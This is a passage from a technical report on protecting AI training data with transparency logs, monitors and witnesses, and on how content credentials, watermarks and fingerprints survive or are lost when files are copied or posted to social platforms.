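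Writing the entries is therefore feasible even for the largest option. Logging Common Crawl's October 2026 archive of 2.16 billion pages would take about 15 days at the lower test rate, so a single log could keep up with a monthly crawl. At 300 pages a second, the log would need 83 days and would fall behind. The tests used certificates, and a log that also had to verify signatures from millions of publishers might run more slowly.

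If all ten million sites logged a root every day, the log would gain 3.65 billion entries a year, more than three times as many as a single pass over the pages would add. Publishers could avoid most of these entries by logging a root only on days when something changed.

Reading the log is a bigger burden than writing it, because every independent watcher has to read the whole log. If an entry takes 500 bytes, a billion entries take 500 gigabytes. That is far less than Let's Encrypt's old logs held, but a small publisher won't download that much to check a few hundred pages, so it would need a search service.

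The best compromise for a dataset's curator is probably to log one root per release and publish the page hashes and addresses alongside it as static files. The log stays tiny, and outsiders can still look up individual pages and check them against the root. The curator could later take the files down, so someone else should keep a copy. Publishers who already sign their pages could log daily roots, which would also cover changes made before a crawler arrives.

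### Deleting from a log that only grows

Privacy laws, court orders and company rules can all require someone to delete data, but an append-only log can't drop an entry without breaking its proofs. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft protocol for recording work that people and AI agents do together, recommends keeping sensitive content out of permanent entries. The log would hold only references or hashes, and the content would be kept in encrypted storage that the owner can erase. The draft acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

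People can sometimes recover deleted data from its hash by guessing. Suppose a clinic accidentally publishes a page that gives a patient's name, date of birth and test result in a standard format. The clinic deletes the page, but its hash stays in the log. Someone who knows the name and the format can try every birth date in a century with both possible results. That makes about 73,000 versions, which a laptop can hash in less than a second. The version whose hash matches the one in the log reveals the patient's test result.

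A salt prevents this kind of guessing. The publisher generates a long random number, the salt, combines it with the page before hashing, and stores it outside the log. A developer then needs both the page and the salt to check the page. If the publisher erases both, nobody can use the hash that remains in the log to confirm a guess about the page.

A salt for a public page is hard to keep secret, because every developer who checks the page needs it. Anyone who saved the salt can keep testing guesses after the publisher has erased it. The entry may also contain the page's address, which may include a person's name. The publisher could salt and hash the address too, but then nobody could search the log for it. Salts also make datasets harder to compare, since two curators who choose different salts will get different hashes for the same page.

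Erasing a salt destroys evidence as well as personal data. A curator who had planted poisoned pages could erase them and their salts and cite privacy as the reason. The log would still show that the entries existed and when they were made, but investigators without a copy couldn't show what the pages contained. Using a salt also doesn't settle the legal question of whether the leftover hash counts as personal data.

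Certificate logs largely avoid the problem because certificates expire. Let's Encrypt divides its logs into sections by expiry date and can close a section once all its certificates have expired. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the closure of the 2025 sections in January 2026. A data log could retire old sections the same way, but a model may stay in use for years after its developer collected the training data. An auditor would then need an archived copy of the log, which brings back the problem of deletion.

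### Logs that exist so far

No public log of training datasets or ordinary web text seems to be in operation as of December 2026. The closest design for web pages is *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing* (2025), which proposes a log of login pages only, to help detect fakes. The log's server would sign a timestamp together with hashes of the page's text and address. The same format could record an article.

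Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) describes a log for the code that websites send to browsers. A site that opts in publishes a manifest of its code in the log, and the browser refuses to run anything else. This would prevent a hacked messaging service from secretly sending altered code to one user. Mozilla has an early prototype in a test version of Firefox and is working with Cloudflare, Meta and the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The system covers only code, so a newspaper could use it and still show different articles to different crawlers.

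Microsoft runs a log that follows the new general standard, with registration policies and receipts. It records the signing of software for some of the company's cloud services. The registration policy runs inside protected hardware, which makes it harder for Microsoft's own staff to bypass the rules for a particular entry.

AI developers have started by logging models rather than data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) compares recent attacks on sites that distribute models with the DigiNotar breach and the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. The SolarWinds attack led to Sigstore, a project that logs signatures on software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* extends this to models, with proof that each signature is in a public log, and lists datasets as a future aim. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a log that would cover datasets, models and the steps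 between them. Each stage's tree would contain the root of the previous stage's tree.

According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA and Google's Kaggle already use a related standard for signing models in their model collections. Users can check who signed a model, but the signature doesn't cover the model's training data.

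## Watch the log, and the people who run it

A public log doesn't stop anyone from adding a false entry. Somebody has to read the entries, recognise the false one and tell someone who can act on it. Engineers call the people and companies that do this monitors. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls transparency logs "useless without monitoring". Certificate logs have had monitors for about a decade, yet in 2025 a company that monitors them learned that it had missed a dozen false certificates for its own service.

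### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website names for millions of devices. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority named Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it was testing its systems and entered the address by mistake.

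An attacker with one of these certificates and its private key could have posed as the service, but only to devices that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept. Cloudflare found no evidence that this happened but couldn't rule it out, because an attacker between a user and the service may leave no trace at Cloudflare's end. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but nobody outside Fina can verify that.

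All twelve certificates were in public logs. Fina revoked five within about half an hour of issuing them and four more after several weeks, but three were still valid in September 2025. Cloudflare had noticed none of them in eighteen months, although it operates certificate logs and offers customers a service that warns of unexpected certificates.

Cloudflare gives three reasons. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. The company obtains so many legitimate certificates that its staff couldn't review them all by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. It had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because they were too noisy.

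Outsiders found the certificates. Someone posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare then received two reports through its programme for security researchers and misjudged both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) posted *Incident Report*, which described the three valid certificates, to a Mozilla mailing list. Cloudflare's staff noticed a public mailing-list report that day and declared an incident about an hour later. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. People who replied to Zhang kept searching and found more suspicious Fina certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle.

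Windows and Microsoft's Edge browser trusted Fina, CyberInsider reported, while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky because Fina could have skipped the logs. Browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging, but most programs that look up website names don't, so unlogged certificates would still have worked in those programs. A data log would have the same gap if developers accepted unlogged pages, since an attacker would not log the poisoned ones.

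### How certificate logs fail

Monitors also check the log's operator. A thorough monitor downloads every entry, rebuilds the Merkle tree and compares its root with the one the operator signed. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, has caught many failures this way. In a 2025 talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, he reviewed 23 log failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log.

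| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The operator promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| The operator added certificates later than promised | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| The operator signed tree heads that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| The operator lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone else obtained the operator's private key | 1 | 1 |

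Only one of the 23 failures came from a security breach. Six happened because the software accepted certificates before adding them to the tree, and Ayer suspects the same cause in four more that nobody has fully explained. Another six came from keeping the log in a database, which can be slow or difficult to repair. The rest included configuration mistakes, such as using a real log's signing key for a test log.

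Ayer estimates that better design would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures. He recommends that a log's server reply only after it has stored a signed tree head covering the new entry, and that operators keep the data in static files. He also wants the software to detect when two logs share a key or two servers write to the same log. The newer static logs already follow much of this advice, and a data log could adopt all of it from the start.

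Some failures would remain. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter calculated a root for the first 65,569,149 entries of the Yeti 2022 log and got a different value from the one its operator, DigiCert, had signed. Ayer traced the problem to a single entry, as he recounts in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). He flipped each bit of the entry's hash in turn until one version fitted the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before DigiCert signed the tree head. DigiCert couldn't replace the signed root, and finding a certificate to match the wrong hash was infeasible, so it had to close the log to new entries.

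Websites kept working because browsers require each certificate to carry promises from at least two logs. Publishers could likewise protect their records by registering each page or daily root in more than one data log, ideally with operators that don't share staff or servers. Certificate log operators are less diverse than the two-log rule might suggest. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, notes that five organisations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, and four of them (DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo) also issue certificates.

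### One log with two histories

A monitor that rebuilds the tree can find problems only in the copy it receives. Suppose an operator wants a developer to train on an altered version of the health agency's dose page, which is page C in the toy log. The operator shows the agency and the developer different tree heads, each with four entries. The agency's has root 83 and covers the genuine page, while the developer's has root 4 and covers the altered page.

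Both tree heads have valid signatures, and the operator can supply a correct inclusion proof for each. When the operator adds pages E, F and G to the log, the agency's root becomes 86 and the developer's becomes 49, again with correct proofs. This is equivocation, and neither user can detect it alone. If they compare tree heads, they have two signed statements that give different roots for a log of the same size, and anyone can verify that the operator signed both.

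A log can also equivocate by accident. Ayer (2017) reported in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* that a log run by the security company Venafi had signed contradictory tree heads. The log was also serving a different certificate at position 90,160 from the one he had recorded earlier. He could show this only because he had kept his own copy.

Early plans relied on users to make such comparisons. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three ways to do it. In one, a browser would save the logs' signed promises for a site and return them on later visits, and the site would pass them to an auditor. Website owners had to install new software for this, and a survey cited in *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) found the necessary feature on at most 0.015 per cent of domains. A dishonest site could also have thrown away what browsers sent it.

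Ayer's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) describes other problems that would arise if every browser queried the logs directly. The logs couldn't handle the traffic, and each query would reveal which site the user was visiting. A new certificate might take a day to appear, so the browser would have to store it and check later. An attacker could then flood the browser with genuine certificates until it dropped the false one. A browser that found a certificate missing from the logs would also need somewhere to report it.

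Chrome instead checks a small sample of certificates against Google's own copies of the logs. Google began in 2021 with users who had chosen a higher level of protection and already shared browsing data with the company. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, proposed extending the checks to everyone who had not switched off Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. For most users, the browser asks about a group of certificates large enough to hide the one it saw. It uploads that certificate only if Google should have a record of it and doesn't. DeBlasio confirmed this arrangement in 2023, in a reply to Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*

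This sampling works much better against mass attacks than against targeted ones. Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, pointed out that Google's document gave a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, while Chrome's code had 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, if an attacker used an unlogged certificate against 300,000 Chrome users, roughly the number of addresses in the DigiNotar attack, about 30 browsers would check it. If the attacker targeted only 100 people, there would be about a 1 per cent chance that any of their browsers would check it.

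AI developers could check far more than browsers can. Meiklejohn and colleagues calculated that the hashes of all 5.8 billion certificates in the active logs of 2022 would take up 185.6 gigabytes, which is too much for a phone but little for a company that stores web crawls. A developer could download a whole data log and check every page in its training set against it without revealing which pages it planned to use. The developer would still have to find out whether everyone else had received the same log.

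### Independent witnesses

A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log's tree heads, so that users don't have to find and question each other. The process has four steps:

1. The log's operator sends the witness a new tree head, with a consistency proof that starts from the last tree head the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and countersigns if the log has only grown.
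3. The operator collects countersignatures from several witnesses and publishes them with the tree head.
4. Users accept the tree head only if it has enough signatures from witnesses they trust.

In the toy log, a witness that had signed root 83 for four entries would refuse to sign root 4. A witness has to store only the latest tree head from each log, and Valsorda found that collecting the signatures added less than a second. But witnesses don't read the entries, so they will countersign a log full of false entries as long as existing entries are not changed or removed.

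Suppose a log has *n* witnesses, a user requires *a* signatures, and a monitor requires *b*. To show the user and the monitor different histories, the operator needs at least *a* + *b* − *n* witnesses to sign both. Valsorda gives the example of users who accept 3 signatures out of 10. Monitors would then need at least 8, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. With only 7, the operator could show two histories without any witness signing both.

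If two sets of witnesses share only one member, the overlap protects users only if that witness is honest. Valsorda's demonstration log requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to Google, the VPN company Mullvad and his own organisation, Geomys, which also operates the log. In principle, Geomys could get Google's witness to sign one history and Mullvad's to sign another, then add its own witness's signature to both. Users of a log with more at stake should not count the operator's own witness toward the required signatures.

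An operator can also hide a recent entry from monitors by giving them an old tree head. The witnesses' signatures include a time, so a monitor can reject a tree head that is too old.

By mid-2026, several organisations were running public witnesses, but mostly for testing. Google listed one for development and one for staging, the last stage before full service, and was still preparing its production witness. It warned against relying on the development witness for any reason. IPng Networks, a small log operator, also ran testing and staging witnesses. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness may well have bugs and that no one is alerted when it fails. Transparency.dev describes an older project, ArmoredWitness, as the first sustainable network that could serve many kinds of logs.

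Chrome's plans may bring in more professional operators. Google (2026) announced in February that Chrome would adopt Merkle Tree Certificates, a new design that makes logging part of issuing certificates and replaces some of their bulky signatures with short proofs. Chrome will rely on cosigners, which sign tree heads much as witnesses do. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, invited test cosigners to apply from July. A data log could use the same kind of service, since a witness needs to see only tree heads and proofs.

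### Who would recognise a false entry

In *Modern Transparency Logs*, Valsorda asks what a log's entries are, who can add them and who monitors them. Domain owners can easily monitor certificate logs because they know which certificates they requested, but who can monitor a log of data depends on the page.

A news publisher is in a similar position to a domain owner. Its publishing system holds every version of every article, so the publisher can compare the log's entries with its own records. The entries would have to contain hashes of the article text rather than of the raw page. The log's operator should also convert addresses to a standard form, because a publisher that watches for one form of an address could miss an entry under another. Cloudflare missed certificates for a numerical address in much the same way.

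A busy newspaper would also face Cloudflare's problem of too many genuine entries. Ayer describes a solution for software in *sourcespotter-authorize* (2026). Google runs a public log of packages written in the Go programming language, and almost every entry is legitimate. With Ayer's tool, developers sign each version they release, and his monitor leaves those versions out of its alerts. An intruder who takes over a developer's code-hosting account can't prevent the alert without also stealing the separate signing key. A newspaper could sign each article's hash at publication and receive alerts only about entries it hadn't signed.

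An orphaned site is much harder to protect. If the owner has died or the company has closed, nobody has a list of genuine pages. Someone who buys the expired domain can register new versions, and those versions will pass a check of domain ownership. A web archive could show that a page changed soon after the domain was sold, but not whether the change was an attack or a new owner's redesign. The safest response would be to keep using the version from before the sale.

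Several institutions could also crawl the page simultaneously and sign what they receive, as Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) proposes. This would expose a site that gave one crawler a poisoned page and the others a clean one. It would not expose a new owner who poisoned the page for everyone, because the signed copies would match.

A monitor can check the entry for a Wikipedia article without the author's help by extracting the text of the version named in the entry and comparing its hash with the one in the log. Any mismatch that isn't due to the extraction program means the entry is false. A match shows only that the text was on Wikipedia at some point, perhaps for a few minutes before a volunteer removed it. The monitor would also have to look at later edits, and it would depend on volunteers to spot a plausible lie.

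A dataset's curator knows how many releases it has made and would recognise an extra one at once. If the curator is dishonest, someone else has to check. Independent researchers could rebuild the release from the same archived crawl with the same programs and compare roots, but only if the curator had published the programs and every setting, and the archive still had the pages.

Even people who could recognise a false entry may not look for one. Messaging apps' logs of their users' encryption keys similarly have too few auditors, which Cloudflare attributes to a lack of expertise, too many competing designs and the cost of working at scale. Small publishers would also need search services, which could leave out entries by mistake or on purpose. Engineers are working on verifiable indexes, which would let a publisher confirm that its search results are complete. Transparency.dev's *And that's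 a wrap!* (2025) describes these as the missing piece of the certificate system, and Valsorda expected them to be ready for use before the end of 2026.

### What a monitor can do next

A domain owner who finds a false certificate can demand that the authority revoke it. If the authority refuses or keeps making mistakes, browser makers can stop trusting it. Browser makers can also drop a log, so SSLMate, Ayer's company, reports faulty logs to Apple and Chrome. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that past removals involved long discussions and that auditors needed concrete evidence, so a vague report that something is missing won't be enough.

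No one has comparable authority over data. A newspaper that finds a false entry could register a signed correction and send it to the dataset's curator, along with the false entry and its inclusion proof. The curator could then withdraw the page, but would also have to contact every developer who had already downloaded it. Developers who hadn't started training could delete their copies. The others would have to test their models for damage and perhaps retrain them.

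A waiting period would give monitors more time. Ayer points out that Go's tools tend to keep using older versions of a package, so the package's owner has a chance to respond before most users install a malicious version. AI developers could likewise use only entries that had been in the log for, say, two weeks. This would help a newspaper that reads its alerts every day, but it would not have helped with the first 1.1.1.1 certificate, which was in public view for eighteen months.

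### Keeping logs after they close

People may discover poisoning years after a model was trained, when the relevant log has closed. Google keeps copies of many old certificate logs, but *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) argues that it can't be expected to do so forever. Valsorda built a prototype that packs a closed log into compressed files for the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Each file holds up to about 16.8 million entries, along with the signed tree head and the hashes needed to check them, so a reader can verify one file without downloading the others. A 2018 DigiCert log with 90.8 million entries took up 61.2 gibibytes in six files.

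Valsorda would prefer operators to archive their own logs. A second institution should also hold a copy, because an operator accused of misconduct has a reason to discard the evidence. An archive of a data log would preserve the hashes and addresses but not the pages, so investigators would also need a saved copy of the text.

### Is anyone really watching?

A developer or auditor can use these questions to judge a data log:

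1. For each type of entry, who could recognise a false one, and have they agreed to look?
2. If a publisher agrees to a test with a harmless false entry, how long does it take to respond?
3. How many alerts does it get in a normal week, and does a person read them?
4. Do the alerts cover every form of address under which someone could register a page?
5. Does anyone independent of the operator download every entry and recompute the root?
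6. How many witnesses would have to sign two histories for the operator to deceive a user, once the operator's own witness is left out?
7. Do those witnesses run as a production service, and do users reject old tree heads?
8. Do developers refuse pages that aren't in the log?
9. Who can remove a false entry from a dataset or stop developers from trusting a bad log, and have they ever done it?
10. Does another institution keep a copy of the log, and does anyone keep the pages?

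## Keep the record attached when data is copied, converted or stripped

A signature or log entry is useful only if a checker can connect it to the copy they have. A photograph or article usually passes through several programs on its way to a training set. Each program writes a new file, and most don't carry the record over. People can also remove a record on purpose or replace it with a false one.

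### Where the record disappears

The flood photograph described earlier carries one manifest from the camera and another from the newspaper's editing program. The newspaper's website will probably serve smaller copies of it for phones and search results, and a program that resizes a picture writes a new file. If the program doesn't copy the manifests, the new file has none. If it copies them unchanged, the resized picture doesn't match the hash and fails validation. The copy has a valid record only if the program signs a new manifest for it, as the editing program did for the crop.

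Simple credits disappear in the same way. Van Loon and Jason report in *Drupal Image Attribution and Content Credentials* (2026) that on Dutch heritage websites, a photographer's name may appear on the page but be missing from the downloaded picture. To deal with this, van Loon wrote two add-ons for Drupal, a program for running websites.

Whether a file keeps its credential also depends on how someone saves it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in which one copy of a video had OpenAI's credential but a copy saved with a right-click had none. A screenshot never keeps a credential, because it is a new file made from the pixels on the screen.

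If the photograph still has its manifests when a dataset builder collects it, it will probably lose them soon afterwards. Download programs commonly shrink every image to a standard size, and the training program reads only the pixels.

A signed article usually keeps its record until text extraction, which discards the tags that hold the manifest. A manifest written in invisible characters could get through extraction, but a later cleaning step could delete them. Even if the characters survive, cutting a repeated paragraph from the article changes the text, so the hash no longer matches. Removing duplicates can also discard the signed original and keep an unsigned copy from another site.

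### What social platforms do to credentials

In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that it had a credential naming OpenAI as the issuer. They posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), every platform removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

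That test used a single video. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran larger audits of whether platforms label AI-generated content. In the first, also published in October 2025, TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools. The second, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used images and videos that a reporter made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool, the platform and the device used to upload it.

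| Test | What the testers posted | Posts labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 15 of 105 images on Instagram |
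| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files in 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 (61%) |

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traced many of the gaps in the March audit to incompatible formats. Meta's tool marked its images with an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA manifests. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's manifests, which follow a different version of C2PA from OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both formats. That would produce more labels, but the ordinary field has no signature, so anyone can edit it.

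A platform can read a credential, label the post and then discard the credential, so that anyone who later downloads the picture gets no record of its origin. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested both whether platforms label such posts and whether they keep the record in the file. On 21 September 2026, they used ten AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of their origin. The researchers posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and checked for labels a day later.

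Instagram labelled 14 of its 17 uploads, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both had valid credentials. The team downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original signals were gone. Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read some, such as Google's invisible watermark, SynthID. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into the files, including as content credentials.

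The researchers used one account on one day, and the four tests used different files and platforms, so the table can't show how fast labelling is improving. All four tests used AI-generated content, but a genuine photograph goes through the same upload process, so its credential probably disappears too. The credential matters more than the label to an AI developer, because a crawler may collect the picture without the label that the platform displays beside it.

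### Removing a record on purpose

Anyone can deliberately remove a credential by taking a screenshot or using a free program that deletes metadata. The result looks the same as accidental loss, so a checker can't tell whether someone removed the credential on purpose.

Some people have good reasons to remove a provenance record. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports content credentials and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software puts those details in the manifest, leaving the manifest attached could expose her, so a law against removing credentials would need to allow for such cases.

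Others remove records to deceive. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "flood" and "war". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and only 14 of those had a platform label. AI-generated posts found through words such as "madewithai" had labels more often. This may be because people who say they used AI are less likely to strip the signals, but the researchers couldn't confirm it.

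### What a missing credential tells a checker

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a missing credential as no evidence either way. This is nearly right today, but if most genuine content carried a credential, a missing one would be some evidence that the content is not genuine.

Suppose a share *c* of genuine items still have a credential when they reach the checker, and no fakes do. The chance of finding no credential is then 1 − *c* for a genuine item and 1 for a fake. By Bayes' rule, finding no credential multiplies the odds that the item is genuine by 1 − *c*. The table shows the effect on an item that had a 90 per cent chance of being genuine, or odds of 9 to 1.

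| Genuine items with a credential | Odds multiplied by | New odds | New chance that the item is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 8.55 to 1 | 89.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.09 to 1 | **8%** |

The relevant share, *c*, is the proportion of genuine photographs that still have credentials on arrival. If 99 per cent had credentials when people took them, but only one in ten of those credentials survived uploading, *c* would be 9.9 per cent and the multiplier 0.90. When platforms strip credentials on this scale, a missing credential is almost no evidence about whether a photograph is genuine.

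The calculation changes if some fakes carry valid credentials, as the AI picture signed by a Nikon camera did. If 60 per cent of genuine items and 20 per cent of fakes carry them, a missing credential halves the odds that an item is genuine (0.4/0.8 = 0.5). A valid credential triples those odds (0.6/0.2 = 3), which is useful evidence but far from proof.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that checkers can deter people from removing credentials only by treating missing credentials as suspicious. That would require credentials on everything, genuine or synthetic, and services that reliably preserve them. Even at 99 per cent coverage, 10,000 of every million genuine items would have no credential, so some honest people's work would be treated as suspicious. Microsoft's assessment of these methods, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, warns that people who film human rights abuses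 may not have access to provenance tools. A developer who rejected every unsigned file could lose most of the evidence of those abuses.

### How browsers stopped a similar attack

A checker can use a different value of *c* for each source. If a newspaper has signed every article since 2025, *c* is close to 1 for its recent articles, and an unsigned one is suspicious. But the checker has to know that the newspaper signs everything. Browsers once had the same problem, because they didn't know which sites should always use encryption.

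People usually typed a bank's address without the "https" that requests encryption, so the browser sent its first request unencrypted and the bank redirected it to the secure version of the site. In 2009, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated a tool that let an attacker on the same network intercept that first request, open an encrypted connection to the bank and pass the pages to the customer unencrypted. The browser never received a certificate, so no certificate check failed. The customer might notice only that the padlock was missing.

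The remedy, called HTTP Strict Transport Security, became an internet standard in 2012. A site sends the browser an instruction, over an encrypted connection, to use only encrypted connections to that site for a set period, often a year. The browser stores the instruction and blocks unencrypted connections to the site until the period ends. This doesn't protect the first visit, so browser makers also include a built-in list of sites that always require encryption.

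An equivalent for data would need several parts:

1. Each publisher signs a policy that states which pages and file types carry credentials, from what date and until when.
2. Crawlers get the policy in a way that an attacker can't block, such as from a public log or a list built into the crawler.
3. If a page should have a credential but doesn't, the crawler sets it aside and alerts the publisher.
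4. The crawler can tell which publisher's policy applies to each file.

When a crawler visits the newspaper's own site, the address identifies whose policy to apply, so the crawler could catch an intruder who had replaced a signed article with an unsigned one. But if it finds the flood photograph on a social platform, the address belongs to the platform, and nothing in the stripped file identifies the newspaper. The checker can't apply the newspaper's policy until it finds the photograph's origin some other way.

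A strict policy can also hurt the publisher that adopts it. If the newspaper's signing system broke down, crawlers would set aside its genuine articles, just as browsers refuse to open a site whose encryption has failed. A new owner of the domain would need a way to end the policy, but an attacker who bought the domain after it expired could use the same method. If policies were in a public log, monitors could at least see the change.

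### Finding a lost record again

A checker can sometimes recover a stripped credential through a watermark, a pattern of small changes to a picture or sound that people don't notice but a decoder can read. The pattern usually holds a reference number, which the checker uses to find the original manifest in a database. Because the watermark is part of the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot or a change of format.

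The other method is fingerprint lookup. The checker computes a perceptual hash of the picture and searches a database for an original with the same or a similar hash. Nobody has to alter the picture beforehand, but its owner must have registered it.

Both methods produce errors. If a watermark detector wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000, a million such pictures will produce about 1,000 false alarms. A stricter setting would reduce these but miss more real watermarks. With fingerprints, the number of false matches per search grows with the size of the database. If two unrelated pictures have a one in 100 million chance of matching, a search of one billion registered pictures would return ten wrong matches on average. Microsoft recommends that a person review possible matches, which isn't practical for a training set of billions of images.

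Attackers can exploit both methods too. They can distort a picture until its watermark becomes unreadable, or copy a watermark from one picture to another, though copying is harder. They can also alter a picture so that its fingerprint no longer matches the original's, or so that it matches a different picture's.

A public watermark detector makes watermarks easier to remove, because an attacker can alter a picture slightly, test it and repeat until the detector finds nothing. Keeping the detector private prevents this, but outsiders then have to take the owner's word for the result. In August 2026, Indicator found public checking tools for only six of thirteen AI companies. In the 243 tests it ran for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, only one company's tool recognised all the images made with that company's own AI.

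Watermarks are less useful for the signed article. A text watermark slightly changes an AI model's choice of words, so a newspaper can't add one to a reporter's finished article. Microsoft adds that paraphrasing can defeat every existing text watermark and that short passages are hard to check. Lookup is more promising, since a publisher could register fingerprints of short, overlapping passages. The checker would then have to compare the copy with the signed original word for word, because a similar passage could still contain a different drug dose.

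### Tests against stronger attackers

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) compares C2PA signatures with three watermarks on 72,000 samples, made by altering each of 12,000 AI-generated images, audio clips and videos in six ways. Stable Signature modifies the last stage of an image generator so that every output carries the same hidden message. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading put a pattern in the random noise that a generator turns into an image.

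The researchers set each detector to wrongly flag one natural item in 1,000. They also tested a combined score, which included a cryptographic proof that an approved model had made the file. The table shows the percentage of AI-generated items that each method detected.

| Method | Unaltered | Compressed, cropped or re-encoded | Redrawn by another AI model | Attacked with watermark-removal tools |
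|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA signature | 99.8 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Stable Signature | 97.8 | 64.3 | 38.9 | 12.7 |
| Tree-Ring | 97.3 | 71.8 | 52.3 | 8.9 |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.3 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 24.3 |
| Combined score | 99.9 | 92.1 | 78.4 | 41.3 |

The zeros are expected because re-encoding changes the bytes that a C2PA signature protects. Watermarks do much better against ordinary processing, but even the combined score detected only 47.1 per cent of images and 37.6 per cent of videos altered by the removal tools. The researchers left out an attacker who steals a signing key, because no signature scheme can detect this unless someone revokes the key.

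The exact figures may be unreliable. The study reports using publicly available checkpoints (copies of the trained models) of Sora and Google's Veo 2. The public can use both models online, but their makers have not released the weights, which an outsider would need to build these watermarks into a model. The study also describes its data as public in one place and as available on request in another. The general pattern is more credible than the exact figures because it follows from where each method stores its information.

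Watermarks also take longer to check than manifests. The study reports 1.2 milliseconds for an image's C2PA manifest, 41 for a Gaussian Shading watermark and 312 for a Tree-Ring watermark. At those speeds, checking one billion images on a single graphics processor would take 14 days for manifests, 16 months for Gaussian Shading and almost ten years for Tree-Ring. A large developer could divide the work among many processors, but would have to repeat it for every company's watermark.

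### Which combinations give high confidence

Microsoft's assessment listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get for a file that was given a C2PA manifest, a watermark and a registered fingerprint. For example, the manifest might be missing, the watermark readable and the fingerprint database unavailable. Microsoft found that 20 of the combinations give high confidence that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements.

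In 16 of the 20 cases, the file has a valid manifest that matches it. In the other four, the manifest is missing or doesn't match, but a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose strict hash does match the file. A fingerprint never gives high confidence by itself, because different pictures can share one.

The strict hash greatly limits what a watermark can recover. Suppose the newspaper had watermarked the flood photograph, and a social platform then removed the manifest and compressed the picture. The watermark might still lead to the newspaper's record, but the compressed picture would not match the hash in it. Microsoft rates this as low confidence, because the checker can't tell compression from a deliberate edit. A watermark therefore restores full confidence only if someone removed or replaced the manifest without changing the picture, which would exclude most uploads to social platforms.

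Microsoft recommends showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the others for investigators. An AI developer could use a low-confidence match as a lead. If a watermark or fingerprint points to the newspaper's signed original, the developer can get that file and use it instead of the copy.

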